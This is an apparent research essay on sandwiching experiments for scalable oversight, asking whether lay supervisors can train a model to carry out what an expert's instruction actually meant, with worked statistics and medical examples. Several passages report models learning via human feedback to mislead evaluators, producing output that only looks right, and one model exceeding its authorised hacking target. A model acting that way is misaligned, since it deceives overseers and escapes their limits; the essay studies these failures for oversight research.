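# Sandwiching experiments on instruction intent, with lay supervisors and expert-held answers

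## What a sandwiching experiment is

A sandwiching experiment tests how well people can supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) model that knows more than they do about a task. The model sits between lay supervisors and experts. The lay supervisors lack the relevant expertise, and they question the model, judge its answers or train it. The experts could supervise the model properly, but they stay out until the end, when they check how well the lay supervisors did. The method belongs to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that still work when the systems outperform their supervisors. The first sandwiching experiment used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. A variant uses instructions instead. An expert writes a request that a lay reader may well misunderstand, and lay supervisors train a model to carry it out. The expert also records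 what the request meant, but neither the supervisors nor the model sees this record until scoring.

### Training on human judgment

A language model first learns to continue text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI closed some of that distance for its GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these, using some 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which assigns each response a number r. They fitted the numbers so that, for two responses A and B to one prompt,

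P(a contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, a contractor is equally likely to choose either; if A scores 2 higher, a contractor would choose A about 88 per cent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, receives the reward model's score for each answer and shifts towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step. Judged by contractors' preferences, the method worked well. They preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time.

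All of this depends on people judging which output was better. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that a contractor's guess could still differ from what the user had meant. Skipping those inputs does not remove instructions that seem clear but that the contractor misreads. The main evaluation could not have exposed such a misreading either, because it also relied on contractors' preferences. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, but some of that agreement could come from shared misreadings.

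Systematic mistakes by judges do more harm than random ones, which tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. When developers train a model on human approval for such tasks, faults that the judges notice lower the reward and tend to disappear, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that a reviewer is least likely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers experimental evidence that training on human feedback can make a model better at misleading its evaluators, so that it seems to improve when it has not. The evaluators for the programming tasks were experienced Python programmers with three to ten minutes to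 decide, so the problem is not limited to novices. Unlike a sandwiching experiment, the study did not compare evaluators of different ability.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to use existing models to practise solving a problem that will matter most with future ones. Some models of the time plausibly surpassed particular groups of people at particular tasks, though none surpassed everyone at open-ended work. In her leading example, medical advice, GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of medical text and could perhaps have advised a sick person better than strangers on a web forum would. But it had also learned from debunked research and uninformed posts, and by default it imitated the mixture. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get it to give the best advice it was capable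 of.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, took up the example and made the task hard by barring the lay group from involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature at any point. They sketch a first attempt in which the group asks the model a question in many different ways and accepts only answers that come back consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. They do not claim that this would always work. It could fail because a model can repeat a popular medical error as consistently as a fact. The set-up is useful because clinicians can mark the advice afterwards, before anybody relies on it.

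Cotra also suggested that researchers first train a version of the model on experts' feedback, and then see whether a lay group could match it another way. The expert-trained model is only the standard of comparison, and the lay group does not start from it. In the discussion of her proposal, Cotra endorsed a strict wording of the rule, under which experts take no part in the training process and none of their data enter it, and she said that she should have emphasised this more. The rule is strict because nobody will have expert data for a task on which a system surpasses every expert. A lay group that had worked from an expert's marking guide, or even from a few expert examples, might pass the test with a method that fails in the one situation it was meant for.

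### Roles, loops and two relaxations

Bowman's group, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a protocol with three parties. The expert evaluators have all the skill and knowledge they need to oversee the task, and they try in good faith to do so. The non-expert participants are equally well-meaning and understand the task, but lack something essential to doing or checking it reliably. Between them is a model that is both capable and misaligned. "Capable" means that a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, would make it perform well. "Misaligned" means that it still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. The lay group therefore has to get the model to use the medical knowledge it already has, without needing to teach it medicine.

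The experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the lay supervisors try to align the model, check the results and try again until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts join only at this point, to review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method based on the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends with a judgment on whether any method of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, on how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

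Bowman and colleagues want a method that eventually succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, with no outside correction. Ten rounds of expert marking give researchers ten chances to adapt a method to those experts, even if the participants never see the marks. Success in the eleventh round is therefore weaker evidence that the method meets this aim than success in the first round on a new task.

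In their own experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered hard questions better than either the people or the assistant did alone. The experiment left out much of the full design through two simplifications, which the researchers call relaxations and expect later work to remove. First, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The researchers argue that success through conversation is nearly as informative as success in the full design, because the answers that people and model reach together could later serve as training data. Second, the researchers used the existing answer keys of two question sets instead of live experts. An answer key makes scoring easy and repeatable, but it doesn't show how well the model might have done under an expert's supervision.

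### What changes when the target is intent

Suppose a statistician writes the instruction "List the significant differences between the two treatment groups." She means differences that pass a test of statistical significance, some of which may be tiny. A lay supervisor will probably take "significant" to mean large or important. The intended answer is the response, or set of acceptable responses, that she meant to get, recorded before anyone sees an output. The supervisor's reading is what the lay supervisors think she is asking for. An instruction is a divergent item when the two call for different outputs, as they do here.

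A wrong answer to an exam question contains something false, but a list of the large differences between the groups can be accurate in every line and still not be what the statistician asked for. A supervisor who checks each line will then find nothing wrong. The 2022 protocol assumes that non-experts understand the task and lack only the means to do it or check it. That assumption fails on a divergent item, where they have misunderstood the task and may not realise it. The expert's role as referee, however, is more secure in this design. Experts can referee exam questions only while they know more than the model does, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. The statistician remains the authority on what she meant even if the model knows more statistics than she does.

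Both relaxations have greater drawbacks here. The argument for a static model assumes that the answers people reach in conversation are mostly right, and so fit to train on. But supervisors who misread an instruction will consistently approve outputs that match their misreading. In a conversation, the mistake affects only one answer, and the model may even correct the supervisor by explaining the term. In training, the same approvals shape the reward model, and the language model may then apply the lay reading to instructions that nobody has judged. A model that initially understood "significant" in the statistical sense could learn to give it the everyday meaning instead. Testing whether and how often this happens requires an experiment with a training step.

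Answer keys are an even poorer fit. If annotators wrote the key from the instructions alone, as the contractors for InstructGPT did, it records how they interpreted the author, and on a divergent item it may contain the misreading under test. A model that shared the misreading would then gain marks for it. Instructions to write, summarise or advise also have many good responses, including some that the author never thought of, so a key written in advance cannot list them all. Somebody who knows the intent has to judge the new outputs. The experts therefore record what they meant before the experiment starts, and assess the trained model's outputs after the lay supervisors have finished.

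### People or small models as supervisors

Sandwiching experiments with human supervisors are slow. An experiment with hired annotators usually takes several weeks to set up, a person can spend tens of minutes on a single hard item, and researchers need many items to get a stable average. Some researchers therefore favour artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model takes the place of the lay supervisor. The weaker model might, for instance, be able to read only part of a long document that the stronger model can read in full. Researchers can then test a new oversight method in hours, on any task that the weaker model cannot manage alone.

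Using models in place of people has drawbacks even for exam questions. Two models from the same family may differ only in ability, in which case the weaker one does best by accepting whatever the stronger one answers, and no oversight takes place. Researchers can create a conflict, for example by prompting a model to argue for the wrong answer in a debate, but that limits them to adversarial methods. They also gain no practice in recruiting, instructing and paying real people.

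The objection is more serious for intent, because the misreadings are the object of study. People misread a specialist's instruction because they know the everyday sense of a word and not the professional one. A small model trained on much the same text as the large one may have learned that "significant" is a technical term, and fail for some other reason, such as losing track of a long input. Researchers could write a misreading into the small model's prompt and see whether the large model ends up acting on it. That would fairly test how a goal passes from a weaker party to a stronger one, but the researchers would have invented the misreading. Small models are a cheap way to rule out bad protocols, but testing a claim about how lay people's feedback affects a model requires lay people, especially since human and model judges can respond differently to the same material.

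### Whether anyone has run one

As of October 2026, no published study appears to combine lay human supervisors, training on their feedback, and an intent that experts wrote down beforehand. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three queries to a preprint archive and one general web search. Those searches did not cover work that trains debating models with human judges, where such a study might well be found.

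Some studies come close to being sandwiching experiments. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary participants' preferences, then asked the same participants to compare four versions: an unmodified model, one trained on everybody's pooled preferences, one trained to suit the individual, and one personalised only through its prompt. Labels such as "Model A" hid which was which. The study has lay feedback, training and blind judging, but no gap between what the supervisor knows and the intent, because each participant was the final authority on what they wanted.

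*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists as supervisors, each of whom knows too little to answer a broad question alone. Such a question goes to a specialist who can only rule out an answer in their own field. The researchers derive an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy from these partial verdicts and use it to guide an automated search for better AI agents. They tested this on finance and medical benchmarks, whose answers are fixed. Unlike a lay supervisor on a divergent item, these specialists know where their knowledge stops.

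In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI system's answers under simple oversight protocols and found no overall advantage for either protocol. In their main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The study had no training step, but a model trained on those judgments would have been rewarded for wrong answers that participants trusted. Bowkis and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still list sandwiching-type experiments as future research. These experiments use tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's evaluation as the ground truth.

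## Whose intent the expert holds

An expert's evaluation can serve as ground truth only if it is clear which standard the expert is applying. The expert might check a model's output against the words of the instruction, what its author wanted, the best answer the field can offer, or what would help the user most. Experts who apply different standards will rarely mark an answer to an exam question differently, but they can give different marks to the same response to a specialist's instruction.

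### Four things an output can match

A statistician working on a randomised trial might write to a model, "Compare the two groups, adjusting for baseline." Each patient has a score from before the treatment (the baseline) and one from the end of the trial (the follow-up), and higher scores are better. The treated group's average was 10 points above the control group's at baseline, a gap that chance alone can produce in a small trial, and 5 points above it at follow-up. Within each group, patients who began one point higher finished half a point higher on average, so the slope of follow-up on baseline is 0.5.

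The model could report any of three effects. The methods behind them are versions of a single regression model, as *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* shows, and they differ only in the slope b that they give to the baseline score:

estimated effect = follow-up difference − b × baseline difference = 5 − 10b.

Setting b to 0 ignores the baseline and gives +5, so the treatment seems to help. Setting b to 1 subtracts each patient's first score from the last and gives −5, so the treatment seems to do harm. An analysis of covariance estimates b from the data. The estimate is 0.5, which gives a treatment effect of 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

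The statistician meant the analysis of covariance. Patients who score unusually high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, an effect called regression to the mean. With a slope of 0.5, a 10-point head start would shrink to the 5-point difference she observed even if the treatment did nothing. Someone who subtracts the baseline scores assumes that the whole head start would have lasted, and so attributes to the treatment the half that would have faded anyway. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* (2021) recommends analysis of covariance partly for this reason, but also describes comparisons of raw change as common among investigators. A lay supervisor who reads "adjusting for" as "subtracting" would make a mistake that some professionals also make.

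Both −5 and 0 satisfy the literal wording of the instruction, and only +5 plainly disobeys it. In everyday English, subtracting the first score from the last is a way of adjusting for the first. A marker who had only the wording could not tell the intended answer from the likely misreading.

The author's intended answer and the technically best answer are both 0 here, but only because she asked for what good practice recommends. If her message had added that she was reproducing an older trial that analysed changes in score, the intended answer would be −5, while 0 would remain the better estimate of the treatment's effect. The best answer can also go further than the request. According to *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* (2014), the general consensus favours an analysis that accounts for all the important characteristics on which patients differed at the start.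 A model that also adjusted for age and severity of illness might therefore produce a more precise estimate than the one she asked for. An expert marking on technical merit would reward that model, though the author may have wanted one simple figure to compare with an earlier one.

The user's interests are a separate matter, particularly when the user is not the statistician. A hospital director deciding whether to keep funding the treatment needs to know how uncertain the 0 is and that the groups started 10 points apart. Otherwise, the director may take the 0 as proof that the treatment does nothing. An answer with this warning serves the director better, even though the answer without it also matches what the statistician meant.

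A sandwiching experiment on intent has to score answers against the author's intent alone, because mixing in the other standards would distort the result. If experts simply reward good statistics, a model that ignores instructions and always applies best practice will score very well. Researchers can also ask for the other three judgments if they record them separately.

### When the context does not settle the meaning

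In the randomised trial, another statistician could have worked out the intended answer without asking. The intent is recoverable, meaning that a competent reader can infer it from the instruction and its context. This takes some knowledge, since researchers can compare the groups in such trials in several ways, as Vickers and Altman (2001) noted in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*. Over many trials the three methods would agree on average, because randomisation makes the expected baseline difference zero. When chance leaves the groups in a particular trial unbalanced at baseline, professional advice favours adjusting for the difference. Guidance issued in May 2023 by the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends adjusting for baseline characteristics to make the results of randomised trials more precise, but it expressly excludes the control of confounding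 in non-randomised trials, where some factor may influence both who receives a treatment and how they fare.

If the same figures came from hospital records, and doctors had chosen whom to treat, the 10-point gap would no longer be an accident. Statisticians disagree about what to do with such a gap. The disagreement is known as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) says he published it in 1967 as a warning about the proper use of analysis of covariance.

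In Lord's story, a university weighs its students in September and June to see how dining-hall food affects them and whether men and women respond differently. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* (2025) retells it with simulated data, in which the women's average goes from 56.20 to 55.75 kg and the men's from 70.90 to 70.08 kg. One statistician compares the changes, finds both very small, and concludes that men and women did not differ. Another uses analysis of covariance, which in effect compares men and women who started at the same weight. If the slope were 0.5, as in the trial, this would put the men ahead by 14.33 − 0.5 × 14.70, or about 7 kg. Both statisticians did their arithmetic correctly, but they define change differently, as *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019) points out. The first defines it as how far a score moved, and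 the second as how far the score ended up from the value predicted by its starting point.

Researchers also differ in practice on whether to adjust for the baseline score. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* (2023) cites a review of change-score analyses in prominent psychology journals, in which 77 per cent of the studies had done so.

Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021) argue in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* that the right analysis depends on how the baseline difference arose and which effect the researcher wants to estimate. If the doctors chose patients partly because of their first scores, adjusting for those scores removes a distortion, and 0 is the better answer, provided nothing else distorts the comparison. If the treatment had already begun when the hospital recorded the first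 scores, it may have caused some of the 10-point lead. In that case, adjusting for the first scores removes part of the benefit, and +5 is the estimate of the whole effect. In a simulation of waist size and insulin levels, Tennant and colleagues set the total effect at 0.200, with only 0.050 of it bypassing the baseline measurement. Adjusting for baseline in that case estimates an effect a quarter the size of the total.

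They reject change scores altogether as a way to estimate causal effects from such data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose account the 2023 paper on target parameters summarises, instead treats the effect on the change as a quantity in its own right, with a direct part and a part that runs through the baseline score. With the statistician's figures, the direct part is 0 and the part through the baseline score is (0.5 − 1) × 10, so the total is −5.

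Each of the three numbers now correctly answers a different question, so a second statistician who picks one is choosing the question for the author. Only the author can say which question she meant. She may even have asked for adjustment while wanting the treatment's whole effect, in which case her method would defeat her purpose. When she records the intended answer, she therefore needs to state her purpose as well as her method, and which takes priority if they conflict.

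### Author, interpreter or checker

When the expert writes the instruction, one person has both the authority to say what it meant and the skill to judge the outputs. The statistician can use the hospital records as well as the trial, because she knows which comparison she wanted. This arrangement suits an experiment on misreading best, since it compares the supervisors' reading with what a person actually meant. One drawback is that an expert who sees a persuasive output may come to feel that she meant it all along, which is one reason for a written record. Instructions composed for an experiment may also be trickier, or tidier, than the ones statisticians give a model in their ordinary work. Researchers can check whether other experts would have understood her by comparing her record with their readings.

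Researchers could instead collect requests that people have already sent to a model and ask an expert to interpret them. That would supply many realistic instructions, including careless ones that nobody would think to make up. But the expert can only estimate the intent. For the trial, the estimate would probably be right. For the hospital records, an expert who habitually adjusts for baseline and one who habitually compares changes would write down different answers, and the model's score would depend on which of them the researchers had hired. A model that correctly guessed what the request's author meant could lose marks for it. The study could still show whether lay feedback moves a model towards the way experts read a request, but the author may have meant something else.

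In the remaining arrangement, a lay person holds the intent and the expert only checks the result. For example, a clinic manager wants to know whether a new treatment is worth its cost, so she asks a model for an analysis and steers it by answering its questions. A statistician then compares the result with the aims she wrote down at the start. This resembles much everyday use of AI, where people commission work they could not do themselves. However, it cannot contain a divergent item, because the manager cannot misread her own request. Instead, she has difficulty expressing what she wants and noticing when an analysis fails to deliver it.

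### The business owner and the lawyer

One objection to using an expert as the checker is that an expert has no authority over what a lay author meant. A commenter on Cotra's proposal described a business owner who has a rough idea of the contract they want but knows little law, and a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The owner corresponds to the lay supervisors and the lawyer to the model. The expert who sets the standard would be a business owner who is also trained in contract law, and the test is whether the ordinary owner and the lawyer can together produce a contract as good as the expert's.

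The commenter expected them to fall well short, because people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. The other examples, of product designers who cannot code and borrowers who know nothing about mortgages, came partly from personal experience. This is weak evidence about what AI systems could achieve, because a model can answer questions at any hour for weeks, and few clients could afford a lawyer who did the same. But the comparison does specify the expert's qualifications precisely. The standard comes from one person who has both the aim and the expertise, as the statistician does when she writes her own instruction.

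An outside lawyer who checks the finished contract has legal expertise but doesn't hold the owner's intent. Suppose the owner wanted to be able to leave the deal if sales were poor, and the draft lets either side end it with 90 days' notice. The lawyer can confirm that the clause is enforceable and point out that it also lets the supplier walk away. But his legal expertise doesn't qualify him to judge whether the owner would accept that risk in return for a lower price. If researchers ask him for one overall mark, it will combine a judgment he is qualified to make with a guess about what the owner wants.

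The owner's authority is also limited, because someone who has never thought about the supplier leaving has no intention about it for researchers to record. If the researchers explained the clause afterwards and asked, their explanation would help form the preference they recorded. It is probably fairest to divide the marking. The lawyer states what the contract does, the owner says whether they wanted that, and the researchers keep the wishes recorded at the start separate from any that emerged once the owner understood the options.

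The objection succeeds against an expert who interprets a lay person's request and against a checker who gives a single verdict, but not when the expert wrote the instruction. Another commenter raised a related worry about moral advice. Lay people and experts can disagree there without either side being mistaken, so moving a model toward the experts' view would not correct an error. This is a good reason not to treat experts' judgments about a user's interests as the user's intent. But what the statistician meant by "adjusting for baseline" is a fact about her, and supervisors who took it to mean subtraction were wrong.

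### Website specifications and simulated users

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest existing study to a sandwiching experiment on intent, and it uses the expert as a checker. It looks at people who commission software by describing it to a model. They often cannot say precisely what they need or tell from the code whether they got it. The researchers therefore assessed the requirements document, which is written before a website is built and lists what the site should do. In their version of the protocol, a non-expert has an intention but makes only a vague opening request, a model writes the document, and an expert judges how well it matches the non-expert's intention.

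Their method replaces open conversation with a tree of small decisions. The model divides the request into topics, such as core functions and visual design. For each topic, the user chooses between options or ranks them, and may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model then summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree. After the last topic, it writes the document.

The intentions in the main test came from language models, and no person had formed them. The researchers collected the components of live websites, and language models used these and other public information to write a specification for each site. The researchers used 37 of these specifications as the "true intent". A language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user with the specification in its prompt. Another model judged the finished document against a list of individual requirements that a language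 model had drawn up, and the score was the share of requirements met.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the documents, the average score rose from 0.359 after free conversation to 0.554 with the decision tree, which is the 54 per cent improvement reported in the abstract. Free conversation was a weak baseline, though, because Gemini's own coding tool scored 0.464 from the opening request alone. The decision tree improved on that score by 19 per cent. Its gain over free conversation was 33 per cent with GPT-5 and 9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tree scored higher on average with all three models, so it does seem to be a better way of getting a hidden specification out of a simulated user.

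The score doesn't measure whether people get what they want, because each specification describes an existing website rather than somebody's wish. In a smaller trial, a real user requested a tool to monitor how quickly a website loads. The specification included a command-line tool for technical staff and an interface for other programs. The user answered three multiple-choice questions and accepted the model's recommendation on two. The resulting document lost marks for omitting both features, though a lay person with that request might never have wanted them. The score also doesn't separate the user's preferences from recommendations the user accepted without much thought.

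Giving the simulated user the full specification removes most of the difficulty lay people have. The simulator can consult the answer whenever the model asks a question, and its goal does not change partway through. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with human annotators on 272 unfinished conversations. The annotators agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their agreed answers 68 per cent of the time. But the annotators also had the specification, so the comparison cannot show how people would answer with only a vague idea of the website they wanted.

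The case for using language models as judges rests on their consistency. In a check of 80 evaluation tasks, three models agreed with one another on 87 to 90 per cent of judgments, and human annotators called only 0.5 per cent of the requirements unreasonable. However, models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and a judge can still mark a reasonable requirement wrongly. Human judges scored some of the finished websites, but in the main test no expert assessed the requirements documents or steered the model for comparison. The study therefore cannot establish the abstract's claim that its users produced "expert-level" documents.

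In the smaller trial, one hired non-expert worked through 10 cases with GPT-5. The score rose as this person answered more questions, and they reported that the system allowed detailed control. With only one participant, the trial cannot show how much results vary between people. It also didn't compare the system with free conversation, so some of the rise may have come from answering questions of any sort. And because the researchers supplied the requirements, even this participant was conveying an intent that nobody actually held.

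Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, which brings their study closer to the full protocol than experiments with conversation alone. They fine-tuned a smaller model on 700 examples and then applied reinforcement learning. In the first version, the reward depended only on the simulated user, with a penalty equal to the share of "don't care" replies, and the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. In another version, they added what they call an expert reward, which a language model computed by comparing the results with the hidden specification, and the score reached 0.559. The expert reward would breach the rule that experts stay out of training, so only the first version is evidence about what lay feedback can achieve.

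Its effect was small and uneven. A second set of results in the same study gives a starting score of 0.532, which is also the average of the scores for the document's five parts, and a gain of only 0.004. Scores rose on the two parts that the researchers had used in training and fell on two of the other three. When GPT-5 wrote the documents instead of Gemini, the same training raised the score somewhat more, from 0.616 to 0.629, with small gains on all five parts. Adding the expert reward brought the score to 0.659.

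Zhou and colleagues conclude that signals from non-expert humans alone are enough to improve the system, but a language model with access to the specification stood in for those humans during training. When that model replies "don't care", the question probably concerns something the specification does not cover. A clinic manager might give the same reply because she is tired, or because she does not see why the question matters. A system that learns to avoid the reply could stop asking about points she has overlooked. The researchers warn that accumulated preferences could amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles on the wrong objective. Their simulated users had the right answer from the start, so such a misunderstanding had little chance to arise.

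## Choosing instructions that only an expert can judge

A misunderstanding can arise only if the supervisors can misread the instruction. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model to "list the patients with acute back pain." In medicine, "acute" describes pain that started recently, so she wants everyone whose pain began in the past few weeks, including the mild cases. A lay supervisor will probably take the word to mean "severe" and expect a list of the patients in the most pain, some of whom have had it for years.

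The instruction is suitable if lay supervisors cannot identify the intended answer unaided, another expert can, and the model has the knowledge to produce it. All three conditions seem likely to hold here, but people who write test items are poor judges of what other people will find obvious, so each one needs a pilot test.

### Piloting an item

For the lay pilot, researchers recruit readers who will not take part in the main experiment and ask each to write down what the instruction asks for. Any list of options should come afterwards, because a choice between "recent pain" and "severe pain" would alert readers that the wording can be misread. The readers should have the same reference sources as the supervisors, but not the model. Bowman and colleagues barred web search when they measured what their participants could do alone. Any medical dictionary defines "acute", so an item that passes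 a pilot under that rule could fail in an experiment that allows searching.

The pilot should also show whether the wrong readings agree, since shared errors do more harm in training than scattered ones. A reward model trained on many people's preferences works rather like a vote. If each of five supervisors independently has a 60 per cent chance of reading an instruction correctly, a majority will be right 68 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to 32 per cent.

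Researchers should therefore measure the competence gap for the group as well as for individuals. In the 2022 experiment, unaided participants averaged 57 per cent on MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Their combined vote, weighted by confidence, reached 66 per cent, matching the model's best score without human help. On the other question set, which tested reading long stories under a time limit, voting raised the score only from 49 to 50 per cent.

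In the expert pilot, other experts read the same text and context as the lay readers and write down their own interpretations. Researchers sometimes skip this step. For MMLU, Bowman and colleagues used an expert score of 90 per cent, which the makers of the question set had hypothesised for a committee of experts but nobody had measured. Assuming a ceiling is riskier when the target is intent, because the experts may disagree with the author.

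When piloting the model, researchers first spell out the intent ("list the patients whose back pain began in the past six weeks") and check the output. If the model still gets the list wrong, it cannot read the records properly, and its failures on the original instruction would reveal little about whether it misunderstood. They then test whether it can work out the intent itself, by showing it a few expert-written examples based on other instructions or by fine-tuning a copy that they later discard. Bowman and colleagues did something similar with five solved exam questions, which raised their model's MMLU score from 57 to 62 per cent, but they conceded that such comparisons were fairly weak evidence that the model had abilities it was failing to use.

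An instruction containing "acute" is worth keeping in these experiments even if the model reads the word correctly from the start, because the supervisors' feedback might teach it the wrong meaning. Such a model would be no use in an ordinary sandwiching experiment, since the supervisors would have nothing to correct. Researchers only need to record how the model handled each item before training.

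### Skill, information and time

Lay supervisors can fall short of an expert because they lack skill, information or time, and the doctor's request can illustrate all three. They lack skill if they don't know the medical sense of "acute". They lack information if an earlier message defined the word for this audit and the model has that message but they don't. They lack time if the definition is on page 41 of a document they have five minutes to read.

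Bowman and colleagues used a gap in skill for the exam questions and a gap in time for the stories, which were about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Unaided participants had five minutes per question and answered 49 per cent correctly, compared with a published figure of 93.5 per cent for people with no time limit. A gap in time is easy to create because almost any careful reader can serve as the expert without the limit.

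Each gap resembles a different problem in supervising more capable models. A gap in skill is like supervising a model that uses concepts its supervisors have never learned. A gap in information is like overseeing an agent that has read thousands of internal files when its supervisor has seen only its summary. A gap in time occurs whenever a model produces work faster than people can check it, and it affects experts too. Zhou and colleagues make this point about software, where users may leave out requirements they know because listing them takes too much effort.

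For an experiment on misreading, a gap in skill is the best choice. People who run out of time know they have not finished reading, and people who see only part of a conversation can often tell that something is missing. They may lower their confidence or ask the model to find the relevant passage. A lay reader who misunderstands "acute" has no such warning, because the sentence still makes sense with the wrong meaning. A time limit is also a somewhat artificial stand-in for a more capable model, since the supervisor could finish the task in another half hour.

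Many items will combine these gaps, and researchers can separate them by removing one at a time. They can give some lay readers the missing message, others unlimited time, and a third group both. If the third group still expects a list of the patients in most pain, the remaining gap is one of skill.

### Models that outscore experts

Exam questions are now poor material for sandwiching because experts no longer outperform the models on them. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts with doctorates. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the set appeared in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent two years later. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection from the same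 set, of 96.0 per cent for Astra, 95.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are OpenAI's own figures and show each model's best result at any level of effort, but no plausible correction would make the experts' score higher than the models'.

An expert who marked such a model's answers without a key would do more harm than good. Assume that the scores of 70 and 96 per cent apply to the same questions, and let x be the percentage of questions that the expert gets right and the model gets wrong. This cannot exceed 4. The percentage that the model gets right and the expert gets wrong is then x + 26. When exactly one of them is right, the model's share of those cases is

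(26 + x) / (26 + 2x),

which is at least 30/34, or 88 per cent. The expert would overrule the model wrongly at least seven times for every time they caught a real mistake.

Models score lower on open-ended professional work. GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent on GPQA but passed only 25 per cent of the research tasks in a set that OpenAI released in December 2025. Scientists wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each task, and a pass required seven points. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of current models on medical tasks, found that three tests of medical knowledge could no longer separate the stronger models. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work, the ten best models had median scores between 47 and 69 out of 100, depending on the kind of expertise.

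These lower scores don't show that experts are still ahead. OpenAI gives no human score for its research tasks, and its table for Astra, which includes HealthBench Professional, has no physician scores. OpenAI also discarded some research tasks that its own models had solved, which lowers those models' scores. In *InclusionMed*, the models were weakest at medical calculation and strongest at communicating with patients, so the medical results don't suggest that they fail mainly by misunderstanding what clinicians want. A task is no use for sandwiching if the model fails it because it can't do the arithmetic.

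The doctor remains the authority on which patients she meant, however much the model knows about back pain. But she also has to recognise whether an output matches her intent. She can check a list of 20 patients against the dates in their records. If she asked for a program to monitor every ward and received several thousand lines of code, she might have no idea whether it did what she wanted, even though she knew exactly what that was. A model could then satisfy her with something that only looked right, as it might with a lay supervisor. The expert's advantage therefore lasts only for outputs she can check in the time available, so researchers should choose instructions that produce such outputs.

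Other experts also lack the author's advantage. A second doctor has to infer the intent from the words and context, and a model may become better at this than the second doctor. OpenAI claims that Astra handles instructions that leave room for interpretation better than earlier models, filling in routine gaps and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. The announcement includes examples but no score. The test OpenAI cites for understanding users' intent measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible hacking task went beyond its authorised target. Astra never did, while its predecessor, without the usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. Staying within a stated limit is a different ability from working out what "acute" means. But if the claim is true, researchers cannot treat a second expert's accuracy as the highest score a model could reach, though the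 author's own record would still be a valid standard.

### Private knowledge is not competence

Whoever writes an instruction can always outperform the model by withholding a fact needed to interpret it. If the doctor asks for the list "in the usual order" and only she knows that this means by bed number, she will outperform every model and every other doctor. Supervisors and models can only guess the order, so a wrong answer doesn't show a lack of competence, and an experiment built from such items would measure guessing.

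Zhou and colleagues tested coding tools against hidden website specifications. Working only from a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", OpenAI's tool met 48 per cent of the requirements and Anthropic's met 60 per cent. An experienced web developer might have done no better, because much of the specification could not be inferred from one sentence. The simulated user in that study could answer questions about the specification, but in an experiment on misreading, nobody in the inner loop can supply the missing details.

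The remedy is to accept an item only if other experts can recover the author's intent from the instruction and its context, without contacting the author. One other expert is too few, because a doctor guessing between two plausible readings will match the author half the time. Researchers could ask five doctors and require at least four to match. If all five were guessing, the item would pass 19 per cent of the time with two plausible readings and less than 2 per cent of the time with four. An item that each doctor has a 90 per cent chance of reading correctly would pass 92 per cent of the time. Where two readings are equally natural, researchers may want to ask more doctors or require all of them to match.

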